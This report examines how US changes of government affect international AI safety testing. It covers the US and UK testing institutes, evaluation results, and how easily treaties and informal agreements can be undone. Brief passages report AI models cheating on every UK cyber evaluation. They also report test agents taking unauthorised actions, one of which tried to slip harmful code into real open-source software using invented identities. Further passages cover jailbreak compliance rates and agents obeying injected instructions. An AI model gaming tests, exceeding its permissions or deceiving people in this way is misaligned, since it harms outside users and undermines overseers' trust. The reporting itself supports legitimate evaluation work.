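# How changes of US government affect international AI safety cooperation and evaluation programmes

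## The testing bodies, the agreements and the US governments involved

Governments cooperate on AI safety to find out what advanced AI models can do, what harm they could cause and how well their safeguards hold. Small government offices that test models do much of this work. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and other countries followed, as TIME recounted a year later. The United States is especially important to this work because most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are American. US commitments rest largely on executive orders (a president's written instructions to federal agencies), decisions by agency heads and voluntary agreements with companies. A new administration can drop or rewrite most of these without a vote in Congress.

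The American office opened as the US AI Safety Institute after President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

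The British office is much larger than the US body. It has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US body gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that also compares AI testing with car safety. The federal road safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, whereas an AI testing body runs tests and sometimes publishes the results but sets no binding standard and cannot forbid a release.

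### One evaluation, from access to report

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. The American and British institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the steps.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and in return planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The testers had access to o1 for only a limited period. The version they received also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their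 prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

The testers used three methods. They put questions to the model, usually with a second model grading the answers and a human checking the grades. They gave it tasks to complete as an agent, using software tools step by step until it succeeded or reached a step limit. Scientific experts also watched it work to judge its abilities in more detail than a score allows. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American testers with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped them with the biology tests.

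For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on four older models: two from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% solved | 35% solved |
| Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% solved | 46% solved |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
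| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% solved | 67% solved |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% solved | 58% solved |

On the American cyber challenges, o1 beat every older model and solved three cryptography problems that none of them had solved, but it fell behind on the British ones. All 40 American challenges were public, while the British had written 32 of their 47 privately. That may explain part of the difference, since public problems can appear in a model's training data, but NIST offered no explanation and cautioned that smaller gaps could be within the margin of error. Two competent testers can evidently rank the same model differently in the same month, which is one reason governments want to compare methods.

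The US institute tested the model's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about research tasks. The new model did about as well as the older ones. It did better with bioinformatics software, especially on DNA and protein sequencing. The British institute ran its own biology tests and withheld the results.

The o1 exercise left out chemistry. The following year OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given early versions of its o3 model to both governments. The Americans tested cyber and biological abilities, while the British programme included chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale AI announced DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the US body. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Many chemical procedures are "dual-use", meaning that the same steps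 can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. The test is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The company also compared the models' risk judgements with experts'. Its research lead, Madhu Sehwag, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. She told FedScoop that they did not, and that models usually answered questions even after flagging them as potentially dual-use. Scale does not circulate the questions, because models can learn a widely shared test.

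Testing ends with a report to the developer, which decides how to respond. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release, then published a summary and a longer technical report on 18 December, thirteen days after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a closer arrangement, in which British testers met OpenAI's engineers about once a week, sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and tested again after the repairs. OpenAI judged that such continuing work can yield more than a single test before launch. It also said the British institute agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but this is the company's account of its own conduct.

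The practice has grown since o1. By May 2026 the US body had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, because testers can't learn what a model could have done if it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) began in November 2024 with a handful of departments and drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026, NIST reported.

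Testing models has also become harder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines such a model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. UK AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. In separate work, it found that a model's measured ability changes with the amount of computing power testers allow it.

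Tests can also cause harm. During British cyber tests in 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into open-source software used by people outside the test, and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations.

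### Why the United States matters more than other members

The United States draws its influence from its jurisdiction over AI companies, not from its testing office, which has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are American companies with much of their staff and computing in the United States, so Washington can regulate the models, the people who build them and the machines that run them. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) conclude in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that Britain lacks both this direct influence over the industry and the European Union's power to shape markets. In May 2024 the British institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies, which allows contact with developers but gives Britain no legal authority over them.

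In June 2026 an emergency US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, as the Norwegian research institute Simula records in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' documentation, dates the suspension to 12 June. As worded, the directive covered foreign engineers in California as well as testers in London. The British institute did test Mythos 5, but in September Anthropic declined to give it the successor, Mythos 5.1, before release. Ticong notes that only selected US organisations could use that model at the time. A foreign testing body therefore needs the company to agree to provide a model and the US government not to block access.

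Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the numerical parameters, so any government can download and test them without permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) had assessed it by 8 July. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. On cyber tasks, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the closed models they matched by four to seven months. A country that lost access to American models could still test open-weight ones, but it would be studying abilities that leading closed models had reached months before. Its findings would also come too late for the developer of a closed model to act on them before launch.

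### The International Network

In April 2024 the British and American institutes formed the first formal link between testing bodies, agreeing to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a wider network. Germany and Italy had also signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, but neither received its own seat. Kenya took the last seat instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

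The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024). The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute was its first chair.

In the founding fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce, the members describe the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from the US foreign aid agency USAID.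 The members had also piloted a joint testing exercise on a model from Meta. The mission statement is non-binding, so it creates no duty in international law for members to test models, share them or stay in the Network.

The Network continued after the administration that founded it left office. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US body hosted the members in San Diego that December, and they met again in Seoul in July 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the same ten members and describes the US aim as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The tone has changed, but less than the new name suggests. In its fact sheet, the Biden administration had also promised to strengthen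 American leadership and to avoid a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation.

### Three kinds of change of government

The phrase "change of government" covers three events, which differ in what they can alter and in how much warning they give.

- **A new president** appoints new agency heads and can cancel a predecessor's orders by signature, as Donald Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.
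- **A new majority in Congress** controls legislation, money and hearings, as the Democrats will on AI from January 2027 after winning both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections.
- **A turn within one administration** changes policy or personnel under the same president, as when officials of the US testing body received a request in 2026 to report informally to a White House office, which two former officials described to the Associated Press.

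Allied governments and companies can plan for the first two, because US elections have fixed dates. A change of policy within an administration can come at any time, and outsiders may struggle to see what has changed. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document or the measures it would use, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

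### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI, which leads to the US AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce their testing bodies around the Bletchley Park summit |
| May 2024 | The United States announces the International Network at the Seoul summit |
| 29 August 2024 | The US institute announces access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
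| 20–21 November 2024 | The International Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 order |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline after a US export-control directive |
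| 3 August 2026 | The White House says its voluntary testing framework is final |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress and prepare through December to take control in January |

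## How easily each kind of US commitment can be undone

A president acting alone can end most US commitments on AI safety, but each commitment's legal form affects how long that takes and who can stop it. The table ranks seven forms from hardest to easiest to undo.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by passing another statute | Usually months or years | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |
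| Treaty with Senate consent | The president, once two-thirds of the senators present agree | In practice, the president | After the treaty's notice period, often a year | None in force; the US has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but not ratified it |
| Binding executive agreement | The president | The president | After any notice period in the text | None on AI safety; a 2017 US–UK agreement covers science in general |
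| Executive order | The president | The same president or a later one | The same day | Executive Order 14110 on AI (2023) |
| Non-binding declaration | The president or other officials, often at a summit | The president | At once, with or without an announcement | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
| Memorandum between agencies | Agency heads | Either agency, or the president | At once, or after any agreed notice | US–UK memorandum on AI testing (April 2024) |
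| Voluntary agreement with a company | An agency and the company | Either side | At once, or after any agreed notice | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) |

Treaties are easier to undo than statutes, even though they are harder to make. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to a treaty but contains no rule for leaving one. President Jimmy Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). George W. Bush later withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the same way, and Donald Trump did so from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Congress can forbid this for a particular treaty, as it did in a December 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

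A statute binds every later president until Congress changes it, which usually takes sixty votes in the Senate as well as a majority in the House. It can still lose much of its effect if Congress withholds funding or an administration does only the minimum the text requires.

A binding executive agreement commits the United States under international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. The president needs authority for it from Congress, from an earlier treaty or directly from the Constitution. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that most commentators read the constitutional authority narrowly. The executive branch maintains that it can make non-binding agreements on practically any topic. They need no vote, which helps explain why so much AI cooperation takes this form.

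Presidents now send few treaties to the Senate. Secretary of State John Kerry told a congressional committee in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Bradley and colleagues report that Bill Clinton's administration submitted about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush's about 12 and Barack Obama's about five. The number of binding executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

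No government office kept a full list of the non-binding agreements, so the three scholars built their own by searching public archives and sending freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies and departments. They collected more than 3,000 texts. Since September 2023, the law has required the executive branch to report and publish some non-binding agreements, including those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. It exempts many defence and intelligence agreements, and it does not make the agreements it covers any harder to end.

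A document's title doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. In the 1990s the United States considered some defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and Britain considered them political commitments. Officials now try to avoid such disputes through wording. A Federal Trade Commission official said State Department lawyers might simply ask him to change "shall" to "intend to".

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

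The United States has signed one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Biden administration signed that day. By October 2026 the United States had neither ratified nor renounced it, according to a status table for the convention. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention has not taken effect because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members.

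Signing a treaty creates only a weak duty. Under the customary law of treaties, a country that has signed a treaty should avoid acts that would defeat its purpose until the country makes clear that it will not join. A president can end even that duty with a letter, as the George W. Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

Ratifying the convention would probably change little for model testing. The convention requires parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people ways to challenge decisions made with AI. It does not cover national defence or most research and development, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. US testers concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which the US government treats as national security matters.

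### Executive Orders 14110 and 14179

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest requirement applied to companies and relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected it and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

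Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

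Revocation cancelled Biden's instructions. It did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under them, or programmes that had another legal basis.

| Part of Biden's AI programme | Support apart from the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and computing clusters | An unfinished rule | Lapsed |
| Instructions to build AI cooperation with allies | The departments' ordinary powers | The instructions lapsed, but officials could continue the work |
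| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | White House budget office memoranda and earlier statutes | The budget office replaced the rules in April 2025 but kept each agency's chief AI officer |
| US AI Safety Institute | A Commerce decision and NIST's general powers | Survived under a new name |
| NIST's framework for managing AI risks | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Survived |
| Pilot programme giving researchers computing power | The National Science Foundation's powers and budget | Survived |
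| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The signed agreements | Survived |

The reporting duty was the easiest to undo because it compelled companies to act and had no finished rule behind it. A commitment could also survive without legal protection. The institute had no statute of its own, and officials could have used the review under Order 14179 to close it, but the new administration chose to keep it.

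That choice fits a wider pattern. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all tried to shape global technical standards, restricted China's access to advanced chips and kept some high-level talks with Beijing open. The chip controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. The most notable change early in Trump's second term was in language, as officials avoided the word "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues wrote within months of the handover, so they could show only what had survived the first review.

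A successor could revoke Trump's Executive Order 14409, on new AI models, as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Leaving and rejoining in climate, health and culture

The Paris climate agreement combines two of these forms, a binding agreement and a non-binding US target for cutting emissions. Negotiators wrote that countries "should" meet their targets, because "shall" would have created a legal duty and the Obama administration could not expect Congress to approve one. Obama then joined without a Senate vote.

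Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement barred any notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's wait, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and the United States became a member again thirty days later, after 107 days outside. Trump began a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, a year after the formal notice.

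In practice, the interruption lasted longer than those 107 days. Trump had said in June 2017 that he would immediately stop carrying out the US pledge, so federal support was absent for more than three and a half years, although the US formally remained a member for most of that time.

A one-year notice period gives a new president a chance to stop a withdrawal only if the previous president starts it late in a term. Trump gave the required year's notice to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2020. Biden won the election that November and cancelled the notice on his first day in office, so the United States never left. Trump began the withdrawal again in January 2025, on the first day of a four-year term. No presidential election fell within the notice period, and the exit took effect in January 2026.

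Some absences last much longer. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s and did not return until 2003 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). That return came under George W. Bush, also a Republican, after UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring. The United States left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly because Biden's administration did not want China to shape global standards while the country was absent. It then announced a third exit, due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

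### How often states leave

To see whether such cases are typical, the same two political scientists searched news archives for exits from international organisations. They counted only treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Among 198 countries and 534 organisations, they found 488 exits since 1914. About 80% were withdrawals, and most of the rest were suspensions. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 average between three and four a year, with no recent rise.

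Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments mostly use withdrawal from international organisations to bargain. A country is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members and its relative power is falling. They find no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, but he cancelled the withdrawal after winning lower costs for the country.

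About half of the countries that leave an international organization later return, according to the 2026 brief. The earlier article *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) gives 40%. Neither figure measures how quickly they return.

That article also tests whether an exit destroys the organisation left behind. It covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, meaning they dissolved or stopped functioning without a successor. It uses a survival model to estimate how each factor changes an organisation's risk of dying in a given year, accounting for differences in region, purpose, scope and membership.

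| Who announced a withdrawal in the previous year | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 (0.711) | No clear effect |
| A founding member | 1.664 (0.669) | About 5.3 times higher |
| An economically powerful member | –36.989 (0.288) | Close to zero in the model |

The estimate for founders is imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from roughly 1.4 to 20 times the normal risk. A coefficient as extreme as the one for powerful members usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such a member left. There were only about 100 of these withdrawals, and organisations died in 0.7% of all the years observed, so fewer than one death would be expected by chance. The data therefore give little reason to think that losing a powerful member helps an organisation survive.

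Still, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas plausibly argue that after a country leaves, the remaining members may agree more easily or reform the organisation. They suggest that the US departure from the WHO may have helped other countries conclude a pandemic treaty, though one with a smaller reach and less American money and expertise. One departure can also lead to others. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017.

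The second Trump administration has been selective about which international organisations to leave. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 bodies. Only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations with US membership, and a few of the others had no member states. The United States stayed in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes.

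### Fragile, but quick to make

Critics have a strong argument that informal agreements are too easy to leave. A country that abandons one breaks no international law, faces no legal remedy, and may damage its reputation less than if it broke a treaty. Bradley and colleagues add that partners can learn more about domestic support from a treaty, because legislators have debated it and voted for it. Washington regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, as non-binding. Obama made it although majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it, and Trump left it in 2018 without needing a vote.

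*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) argues that governments choose informal agreements partly because they remain free to change or renounce them. Such agreements also let governments act quickly and quietly and avoid ratification. Lipson points out that they can cover major issues, as when Washington and Moscow settled the Cuban missile crisis informally.

Interviews with US officials support the point that non-binding agreements are quicker to make. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that partner agencies in countries such as Canada, Australia and India can sign only non-binding agreements on their own authority. A binding agreement has to involve higher levels of government, which can take years. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding agreements because her agency might lose the money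 to carry out what it had agreed. Antitrust officials used non-binding agreements to build trust with newer partners before considering binding ones.

Some informal commitments have also outlasted the governments that made them, when later administrations still had a use for them. William Howard Taft, as secretary of war under Theodore Roosevelt, defended an arrangement over cities at the ends of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will", yet later administrations continued to observe it. Ronald Reagan attacked the SALT II nuclear arms treaty, which the Senate had never approved, but his State Department said in 1981 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Reagan repeated that commitment in 1985, though Lipson notes that it always depended on Soviet conduct.

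Congress can also turn an informal commitment into law. It passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to implement the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of world trade. American banking regulators likewise based binding rules on the informal Basel Accords.

The critics are therefore right that informal agreements are easy to abandon, but a treaty is not necessarily better, because where the Senate would reject one, the realistic alternative is often no agreement at all. The claim that informal agreements are easy to rejoin is weaker. A new president can rejoin without a vote, but only if the other members have kept the work going. Trust may also take longer to recover. Research cited by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states that leave treaties gain a reputation for inconsistency, and that other countries then ratify fewer treaties with them.

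Nobody has measured how often informal agreements fail. The data on withdrawals exclude them, and Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway counted the agreements US officials signed but did not measure how long officials kept to them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The figures on withdrawal do not directly apply to the International Network of AI testing bodies, because it is based on a non-binding mission statement, not a treaty. Even if the two findings on organisational survival applied, they would support opposite predictions, because the United States was a founding member and is the most powerful member. A member could also stop contributing without leaving, which a count of withdrawals would not capture. For example, the US testing body could attend every meeting but share no models or results.

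AI also develops much faster than climate or health diplomacy. Less than two years passed between the joint tests of o1 and the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cyber capability. The US returned to UNESCO in 2023, five years after its second exit. An equally long absence from AI safety cooperation would leave other countries' testers far behind the models they were meant to assess.

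Other countries would also find it harder to make up for a US withdrawal from AI testing than from the WHO. WHO members can replace some American money and staff and continue to share disease data among themselves, but AI testers need access to models that American companies own. US law can block that access, as the export-control directive of June 2026 did.

Other differences favour AI cooperation. Closing the US testing body would save very little money, and the body gives the government information about cyber and biological dangers that an administration of either party would want. The United States has tended to stay in organisations that serve its interests and give it influence, and so far its AI testing programme does both.

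## What happened to the US testing body after January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president in January 2025, although no statute protected it. The Trump administration gave it a new name and stated purpose, and the institute signed testing agreements with more companies. In 2026 it lost two directors in three months, and officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed.

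| | US AI Safety Institute (to June 2025) | CAISI, later CAISSI (since June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Directors | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | Collin Burns and Chris Fall in 2026, then Arvind Raman as acting director |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million |
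| Staff | Mostly recent hires, whom planned cuts threatened in early 2025 | Further departures by November 2026 |
| Main risks tested | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber, biological and chemical, plus security flaws and political bias in Chinese models |
| Published assessments | American models, including o1 | Mostly Chinese models |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

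### From safety institute to standards centre

Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, had directed the institute since February 2024. She left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. Later that month, TechCrunch's *US AI Safety Institute could face big cuts* (2025) reported that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 employees. The plan targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two of federal work and have weak protection against dismissal. The institute was especially exposed because it was only about a year old. The figure of 500 covered all of NIST, so it doesn't show how many people the institute lost.

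In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had also changed its instructions to outside research partners, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and asking partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the conversion on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also said the body would ensure that commercial AI met national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language somewhat contradictory and saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation".

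NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the body's current web page, lists six tasks and is more specific than the speech. The body writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and tracks how widely people adopt foreign AI. It looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. It coordinates testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It also represents American interests abroad and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments.

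Two parts of that list depart from the institute's original purpose. The body's work came to include explicitly evaluating competition with other countries and resisting foreign regulation. The list also calls for a focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That wording puts less emphasis on dangers that are harder to show in a test, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, but doesn't exclude them.

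The second change of name mattered much less. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order probably explains the name CAISSI. CAISSI's tasks are almost the same as those that SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy, listed after the 2025 conversion, with "SI" in place of "AI".

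### What the AI Action Plan asked of it

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which gave CAISI more work than Lutnick's statement might have led people to expect. Its main instructions to the body were to:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that know about cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
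- assess whether adversaries' AI systems could bring security flaws or foreign influence into American infrastructure and business
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and publish the results where appropriate
- publish guidance for federal agencies that run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods
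- help the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation with a programme on how AI systems reach their outputs, how people can control them and how well they withstand attack.

The plan also told federal agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. Regulators were to explore using evaluations when applying existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

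Much of this would have fitted the Biden-era institute. Research on understanding and controlling AI systems is a central part of what researchers call AI safety, though the administration avoided the term. The plan was a policy document, so it provided no money and a president could replace it at any time, but it gave CAISI a mandate from Trump to continue tests that had begun under Biden.

### A flat budget and help from other agencies

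The institute's initial budget was $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the same yearly sum for November 2026. The budget was therefore no smaller under the new administration, but it had not grown with the workload. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and its agreements with companies had increased from two to five. OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money and support. ABC News also reported staff departures, without saying how many.

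The TRAINS taskforce helps make up for the small budget. Its members lend the testing body experts and technical equipment, develop tests together, and attack models in joint exercises to find weaknesses. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Pentagon was a founding member, along with its AI office and the National Security Agency. The Energy Department and ten national laboratories also joined, as did Homeland Security, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health.

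The testing body chairs the group, whose original remit also covered radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. That range is wider than the examples in the current task list. Some of these subjects require secret information that a civilian standards agency would not normally hold. The Energy Department's laboratories, for instance, design nuclear weapons, so they can judge whether a model's answer about them is dangerous.

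The TRAINS taskforce carried out a Biden memorandum on AI and national security, but it grew under Trump. It's hard to say by how much, because NIST named no new members and the founding list mixes whole departments with agencies inside them. The taskforce's survival makes sense because it served defence and intelligence agencies, which, after January 2025, still needed to know what new models could do.

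### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered ability, cost, security and political content. Some were public, and others were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

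The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

The models differed more on security. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow those instructions instead of the user's. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the misleading Communist Party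 narratives that CAISI had chosen to test.

Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The US government wants to sell American AI abroad, so it has an obvious interest in such a result. The measurements deserve more trust than his conclusions, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and other testers can download them and repeat the public tests. The measurements are also useful to any government or company deciding whether to build on a Chinese model.

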